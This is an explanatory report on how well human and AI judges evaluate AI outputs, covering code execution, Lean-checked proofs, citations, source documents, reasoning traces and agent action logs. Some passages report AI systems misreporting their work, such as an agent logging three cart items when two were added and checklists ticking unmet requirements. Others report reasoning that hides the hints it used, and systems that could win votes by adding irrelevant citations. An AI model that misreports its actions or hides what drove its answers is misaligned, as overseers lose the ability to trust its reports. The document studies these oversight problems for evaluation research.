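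The low starting scores partly reflect how the researchers built the pairs. GPT-4 wrote every wrong program and none of the correct ones, so a judge that favoured GPT-4's style would repeatedly choose wrongly. Findeis and colleagues suspect that AI judges favour text resembling their own. The scores therefore don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. On pairs like these, though, running the code would change which program the system learns to imitate. A reward model fitted to the judges' unaided verdicts would tend to favour the wrong program, and one fitted to their verdicts after a run would tend to favour the correct one.

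Running the code did not help on every task. On simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models already scored above 97% by reading, agreement with the right answer fell by up to 9%, perhaps because the testing tool introduced errors. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, one judge without tools beat every version that could run code. Even on the competition problems, the judges chose the wrong program more than a quarter of the time after running tests.

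### What a run misses

Running a program shows how it behaves on the inputs tested. If a program fails on a fraction $f$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests is $(1-f)^n$. A program that fails on one input in twenty passes three tests 86% of the time, and an evaluator would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment wrote 2.4 tests on average.

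Well-chosen tests are much better at finding faults than random ones. The shop's program gives the right answer for any customer whose records all date from the same month, so an evaluator could check dozens of those customers and miss the fault. One customer with records from two different months can expose it. But to choose that customer, the evaluator needs some idea of what might be wrong, which usually comes from reading the code or knowing the data.

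Failures outside the program are easy to overlook too. When Wang and colleagues gave models the right documentation, three of the four reached the intended service about 90% of the time, yet fewer than 1% of their programs also checked for an error reply and handled exceptions. Those programs would look fine while the service was working. When the researchers explicitly asked for these safeguards, nearly every program that reached the service included them.

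A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In a small trial with live services by Wang and colleagues, nine requests missed their intended target, but five of them came back marked as successful because another endpoint on the same server accepted them. An evaluator who looked only for an error message would have approved all five.

Security faults often leave the output unchanged. The customer program could produce a correct list and also save a copy in a folder that anyone on the network can open. To notice this, an evaluator would have to read the code or inspect the files the program wrote. Evaluators also have to read the code to judge maintainability, since a tangled program and a clear one can print the same result. Zhuo and colleagues let voters rate maintainability and efficiency separately from correctness, though these ratings were optional.

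The request itself may also be flawed. The shop owner asked for each customer's most recent record, but an older record might hold the only phone number. A corrected program would delete that record, as she asked, and pass every test based on her request. She would discover the problem only by thinking about what she needed the list for.

### What remains to inspect in a computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of untested inputs by using formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so an accepted theorem holds in all the cases it covers.

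On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came with no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

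Nobody could have approved this proof by reading it, yet one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several checkers had accepted. The checkers established that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still had to establish what the theorem stated, what it assumed, and whether the checkers were reliable.

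Lean can confirm that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. No proof of it could pass, but if a similar mistake made a hard theorem trivially true, Lean would accept an easy proof.

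Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

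Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the Xena Project counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it.

A formal statement about the zeta function expresses the intended claim only if the function is defined correctly. Experts have reviewed Mathlib's definitions. By contrast, the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of mid-November, Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The author regards the successful proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is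 right, since an incorrect definition would probably have made it unprovable.

Every proof rests on axioms, which are assumptions it doesn't prove. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the logic would be valid. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends checking this list. A person then has to recognise which axioms are standard.

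In July 2026, a false, AI-assisted disproof of a famous conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Two checkers can therefore agree and both be wrong, as two people can, although separately written programs are less likely to share a mistake than two readers of the same tidy code.

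Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who describes the project in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The guarantee still depends on set theory being consistent and on the software used to build and run con-leche working properly. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which reduces the second risk because it uses a different compiler. Both versions accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers by outside contributors. They all worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

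A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. An AI translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts it. The formal theorem is then proved, but the written argument hasn't been checked. This problem doesn't arise for Alpöge, who published no written argument. Mathematicians can rely on his theorem now, but they still have to work out why it is true from 17 million lines of code.

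## What changes when evaluators read the sources?

Evaluators can check a factual answer by opening the page it cites and comparing the two, which is the closest equivalent to testing a program by running it. Suppose the shop owner asks an AI system how long she must keep her sales invoices, and the system answers "six years" with a link to a tax authority's page. The page may not support the answer, and she may vote without opening it. Her vote will usually be stored with the answer, so anyone can see the citation, and researchers can compare the claim with the page later. But the data may not show whether she opened the page, which largely determines what her vote means.

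| What happened | What her approval can mean |
|---|---|
| The answer has no citation | She found it plausible or already knew it |
| It has a citation that she didn't open | She found it plausible, and the link may have reassured her |
| She opened a page that supports the claim | The answer matches its source, if she read the right passage |
| She opened a page that doesn't support the claim | She missed the mismatch or approved for another reason |

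If she doesn't open the link, she may not be able to tell a page that confirms the six years from a page about parking permits. In that case, training on her votes wouldn't make the system more likely to give the supported answer. If she does open the link, her approval is still only as reliable as the page, which may be out of date.

### What a link does to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of a link separately from the effect of its content. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people's citations led to relevant web pages, and other people's led to random pages from earlier participants' questions. The chatbot did not use even the relevant pages to write its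 answers, because the researchers found them by searching the web for the text of the completed answers.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust about as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only about one cited answer in ten. (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports hover and click rates below 25% on every platform in its user study.) Participants who checked a link tended to trust the answer less. The researchers didn't choose who checked, so doubt may have led people to check, or checking may have made them doubtful.

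Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This*, showed 5,151 American adults an example chatbot conversation, sometimes with source icons below the answer. Labels showing sources or confidence slightly affected first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. In earlier interviews, one user said a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research".

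### Votes from the public and from researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from visitors to a public website. Each visitor asked a question, two anonymous AI systems searched the web and answered it, and the visitor voted on the answers. For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline split the answers into claims, fetched the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

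The researchers then added these counts to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the general strength of each system, $d_k$ is the normalised difference between the two answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with a one-unit lead on either feature would win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

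The votes can't establish that nobody opened the cited pages. Many of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting their claims. For example, the page covered a related subject, or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter could open such a page, skim it and be satisfied. The AI pipeline may also have mixed up some supporting and irrelevant citations, which would bring the two coefficients closer together. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that voters liked.

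Evaluators can reasonably prefer answers with links even if they never open them, as long as systems that cite more also tend to be more accurate. But if answers with irrelevant links get almost as many votes as answers with supporting ones, a system trained on those votes can get more of them by adding links without improving its research.

Researchers voted differently in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions. In the first phase, the voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both systems in a comparison worked from the same 30 passages or abstracts, and the platform removed differences in formatting.

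| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | The public | Researchers |
| Sources behind the two answers | Each system's own web search | The same passages from papers |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154, with contradicting ones included |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Included above |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |

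The researchers may have opened the papers, recognised a paper from its authors and year, or known the subject well enough to spot a false claim without looking at the citation. Neither study tested these explanations. The studies' categories also differ. Zhao and colleagues grouped contradicting citations with irrelevant ones, so contradicting citations may account for some of SciArena's negative coefficient.

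Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share that goes to source $i$. Four citations of the same paper score 0, and four citations of different papers score 2. An answer's chance of winning was 1.8 points higher when its citation diversity was one standard deviation above its rival's, but 3.5 points lower when its total number of citations was one standard deviation above its rival's.

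This seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations. A likely explanation is that their count also captured the benefit of variety. Hou and colleagues held variety constant, so a higher count mostly meant citing the same papers again. The analyses also differ in their other controls and the votes they include, and both are correlational.

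Hou and colleagues found the same preference for fewer but more varied citations in 169 votes from ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions. The effects were larger there (+11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number). These voters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, which readers can see without opening the sources. People had access to the cited sources in both datasets, but we don't know how often they inspected them.

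AI judges had no such access. Hou and colleagues gave four of them the same pairs of answers and tampered with the reference lists. Wrong years and scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, though a person who clicked one of those links would probably have noticed at once.

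Zhao and colleagues also tested 2025 AI models as judges on SciArena votes. The best model agreed with the human voter 65% of the time. In a separate check, a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. The models' lower agreement could come from missing sources, missing expertise or different tastes.

### The same judge with and without the source

Researchers can separate these causes by adding the source to a judge's input and changing nothing else. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, did this on several public datasets in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They drew many of their predictions from a theory of control systems and wrote them down before the relevant runs, though in a private record that outsiders couldn't check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from the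 theory failed, so their measurements are more useful than the theory.

In one case, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. This was false, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply, which looked sensibly cautious on its own, found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to the price range.

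For a broader test, Kumar and colleagues had three AI judges assess 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of faulty items flagged} + \text{share of sound items left alone}\right)$$

A judge that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored hardly any better without the document. Three judges are too few to establish a limit on how well a judge can score without the document. A model with more knowledge might detect more false claims that way, but it still couldn't determine what an unfamiliar document said.

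Missing evidence does not always make a judge too lenient. On summaries of news articles, the judge without the article objected to almost everything.

| What the judge saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Summary and article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Summary, article and a correct reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

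The article helped mainly by stopping the judge from rejecting sound sentences. The exact figures are less certain because a small AI model decided which complaints matched the marked errors in this test. Adding a correct reference summary written by a person undid most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the judge compared the two summaries because this was easier than searching the article, and then objected to true details missing from the reference summary. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

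Giving the judge an irrelevant source also increased its false complaints. It made 20.9 per error-free answer when researchers gave it a source for a different question, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. In Search Arena, by contrast, irrelevant citations made the public more favourable. One possible reason for the difference is that the judge had the document's text, while many voters may have seen only a link.

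An AI judge can have the right source and still fail to understand or use it. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the judge on 166 answers to questions, giving it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It still found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the standard the researchers had set in advance. When they instead removed the closest sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled.

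This makes short excerpts attractive for people too, and Google DeepMind researchers have studied evidence that an AI system selects for people to read. But the second-floor case shows a limitation of excerpts. One sentence with a price is enough to refute the claim that the passages give no cost, but to confirm that claim, an evaluator would have to know that no price appears outside the excerpt either.

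### Revising on an uninformed judge's reports

Developers also use judges to tell a system what to fix. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions that set requirements such as a length, a format or certain keywords. A judge listed the faults it saw, the model that had written the response revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the new version met.

The responses met 84% of the requirements at first. After revisions based on reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it a report, the responses met 87%. Unlike the judge, the model had the instructions and could check its work against them.

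Revisions based on the uninformed reports fixed 90 unmet requirements, about the same as the 98 fixed by revisions made without reports. But the revisions based on reports broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met, compared with 56 for those made without reports. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were broken by changes elsewhere in the response. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of revision based on reports lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

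This judge was less informed than most because it hadn't seen the user's request. In a follow-up on the same subset, Kumar and colleagues showed it the request without the specific requirements, as if those were in separate instructions from the developer. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

Results on two other tasks were less clear. In question answering, the judge saw the question but not the source. In arithmetic, it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

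| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a program that knew which items were wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In question answering, reports from a judge without the material did about as badly as a bare request to revise. In arithmetic, the bare request was by far the worst. Kumar and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the model had nothing new to consult and changed correct solutions under pressure. Reports from the judge with the material didn't help in arithmetic either. When the experiment was repeated with a judge from a different company, its reports improved performance on all three tasks if it had the material and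 lowered performance on all three if it didn't.

These models revised individual answers and were not trained on the reports. The results show how uninformed criticism can damage good work, but not what a system would learn from many rounds of training on such criticism.

### Evidence one click away

People have to choose to open a document, and page design can make that easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labeled each claim true or false and gave a confidence level. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen and had five minutes to decide whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

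Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than in the studies of links. This may be because nobody had to leave the page or because fact-checking seemed more serious than asking a chatbot a question, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. In pilot sessions, people had concentrated so much on the documents that they neglected the AI system's verdict. The researchers therefore added the time limit and changed the main question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict.

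Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Half of all the verdicts were correct, so about 67% of the ones participants used were correct. We can't tell how much of this increase from 50% to 67% came from the documents, because every participant had both the documents and the system's stated certainty. We also can't tell how much of the 36% was over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice that a person would have rejected unaided, because nobody judged the claims without the system.

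Participants who opened the evidence also had to judge whether to believe it. The researchers had removed the publishers' names from the documents, and participants tried to use other clues to work out how reliable the documents were. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

Warren and colleagues also varied what the AI system wrote about its verdict. Among participants who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who also read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so they may have given some participants enough information to decide. All three groups were about equally likely to use the system's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

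## Does seeing the reasoning improve judgement?

AI systems can also show evaluators how they worked. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing the web, can leave an action trace that lists the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked, often with reasons and screenshots.

A reasoning trace can give an evaluator evidence to check, or it can just persuade them. Suppose the system that told the shop owner to keep her invoices for six years also shows its reasoning. If one line reads "the six-year rule applies to companies, and this shop is a company", she can spot the mistake, because she runs the shop as a sole trader. If the line instead reads "I considered the alternatives, and six years is clearly right", she has nothing to check, but she may feel surer of the answer. If she reads the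 first line without checking it, that line also does nothing more than persuade her.

### What a trace can leave out

Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B, and see whether a model that then picks B mentions the note. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The rate depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone reading its reasoning after a helpful hint would usually think it had solved the puzzle unaided.

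Training affects faithfulness too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers made a model's reasoning 10–14 points less faithful. Rewarding the visible reasoning can also change what it reveals.

Users of commercial products often don't see the full chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a product may hide it, show a smaller model's summary, or display only a label such as "analysing".

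Readers who see a model's complete reasoning can still misjudge which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that twice checked its work on a geometry problem, in nearly the same words. The researchers restarted the model repeatedly from points along its reasoning and measured how often it reached the same final answer. The first check did not change that rate, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

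In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which of four earlier steps in a model's reasoning, if removed, would change a later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn why a model gave its answer. It matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the written argument is valid, since they can check each step without knowing how the model used it.

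### AI judges with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed ten AI judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got only 23.2% right. Each judge replied "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The results below count "certain" as approval and cover four of the judges (without the reasoning → with it).

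| AI judge | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 34% → 25% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 47% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 38% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 49% → 69% |

When Qwen3-8B judged answers with the reasoning visible, its overall approval rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%, and its approval became almost useless for identifying correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 became more selective, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught even more errors, but it also did not approve nearly half of the correct answers.

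Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges accept reasoning too readily, while strong ones can sometimes use it as evidence. All seven judges they class as weak became less accurate on these questions when they saw the reasoning. One of them, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was the most accurate of all ten judges without the reasoning, at 79.4%, but fell to 52.8% with it. A judge that does well without seeing the reasoning may still be easily persuaded by it.

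The strong judges' gains also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When the slightly larger Qwen3-14B answered the questions, seeing its reasoning made none of the three strong judges more accurate. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered them, seeing the reasoning made all three much less accurate. GPT-4o approved 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong. If so, a developer who tests a judge on a weak model's reasoning could get a misleadingly good result.

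On easy questions, where most answers are correct, a judge can score well by approving nearly everything. On school arithmetic, where 94% of answers were correct, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the reasoning it approved 99% of answers, and a judge that approved everything would have scored 94%. On harder mathematics problems, where half of the 140 answers were wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 68% to 58%.

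The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own, and stronger models have since appeared. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often a current judge would make these mistakes, particularly if it worked through the problem first.

### Strange reasoning, same answer

To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues altered the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. They first inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, which interrupted the reasoning without adding errors. They then made some or all of the statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100.

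Placing the true statements at the start of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's approval rate from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When all four statements were false, Qwen3-8B's rate fell further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 23.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate hardly changed with either version and stayed above 90%. For most judges, the statements had less effect at the end of the reasoning than at the start.

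Tu and colleagues infer that even weak judges can detect a flaw if it is obvious enough. However, none of these flaws affected whether the answer was right. About 45% of the answers in this test were correct, but after the true statements were added, DeepSeek-V3.1 detected something odd and approved only 1%, withholding approval from almost every correct answer.

### Reasoning as persuasion

People can gain from seeing the reasoning even when they couldn't solve the problem themselves, though the evidence is thin. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five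 conditions.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But in their own data, people shown the full reasoning accepted more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain differences of several percentage points.

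The participants also rated how well each kind of text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time. Yet the one-sided argument was written afterwards by a different model that had played no part in producing the answer. It made people feel they understood the AI's process without describing that process.

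Lack and colleagues offer an explanation for such reactions, though they ran no experiment. They argue that step-by-step text makes software look like something that thinks, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They would discourage people from asking models for reasons. Part of their case applies even when the reasoning is faithful, because a reader might accept a wrong answer after seeing a trace that perfectly describes how the model reached it. But following this advice would also remove reasoning that an evaluator could check, and the results from Palod and colleagues give some grounds for asking for arguments on both sides instead.

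The content of displayed reasoning matters as well as its presence. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or no thoughts, and their trust in it and sense of its empathy differed across the three conditions. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a model rewrote long reasoning as three reasons for the decision, worded as if someone were working it out in the moment, so readers of that version would see none of the reasons against the decision.

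People may learn very little from arguments alone about whether an adviser is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss tricky questions, many of them about physics or probability, with an AI assistant. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67%. The experiments used conversations rather than displayed reasoning, but an evaluator reading a reasoning trace without any outside check is in a similar position.

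### Looking for errors in an agent's trace

An action trace has an advantage over a chain of thought because an evaluator can often compare it with what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and regular screenshots.

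In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could watch, correct or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser had only two.

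Participants found the standard trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three summaries, which could account for some of the difference. Several people who approved a wrong answer said the process seemed sensible, including one who wrote that it "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A sensible plan can fail at a single step, and a flowchart may not show that step in enough detail.

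The third study compared the ordinary trace with one that also had a checklist linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Each person judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | With checklist | Hedges' $g$ (95% interval) |
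|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1–7) when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |

The intervals are wide enough that the checklist may have made no difference to accuracy or speed. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is the most worrying result. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. An evaluator could easily take that tick as independent evidence, though it only repeated the agent's mistake. Participants had the trace in both conditions, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the trace improves judgement.

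### Right answer, bad steps

A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the 6 in each number and get the correct answer, 1/4. An evaluator should approve the answer but reject the reasoning, since the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. If a dataset records only "approved", nobody can tell whether the evaluator was judging the answer or the reasoning. Rewarding the answer could teach the model the trick, while marking it wrong would teach a reward model that 1/4 is a bad answer, so the evaluator needs to give a separate verdict on each.

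*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer: two errors cancel, an invalid method gives the right number by coincidence, or a correct equation suddenly appears after a series of wrong ones. Estimates of how often this happens depend on what counts as a reasoning error. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers to mathematics problems (6.6%) had low scores for their reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that invalid reasoning very rarely led to correct answers in mathematics, but that AI judges comparing two responses often chose the right one while giving a flawed critique.

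Many errors in a trace are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but ended in a correct answer. In 22 of them, the model made the error in an exploratory branch, repaired it, or made it somewhere that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the other two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Giving the evaluator the correct answer wouldn't have exposed any of the 24 errors, because the final answers matched it.

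Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one image with a short description, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning sound or altered it by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then separately rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

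| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Agreeing with the verdict may have made people less critical, or noticing a flaw may have made them disagree, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

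Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 47.0% of cases with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while their agreement and trust barely changed. Those rates include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for missing steps.

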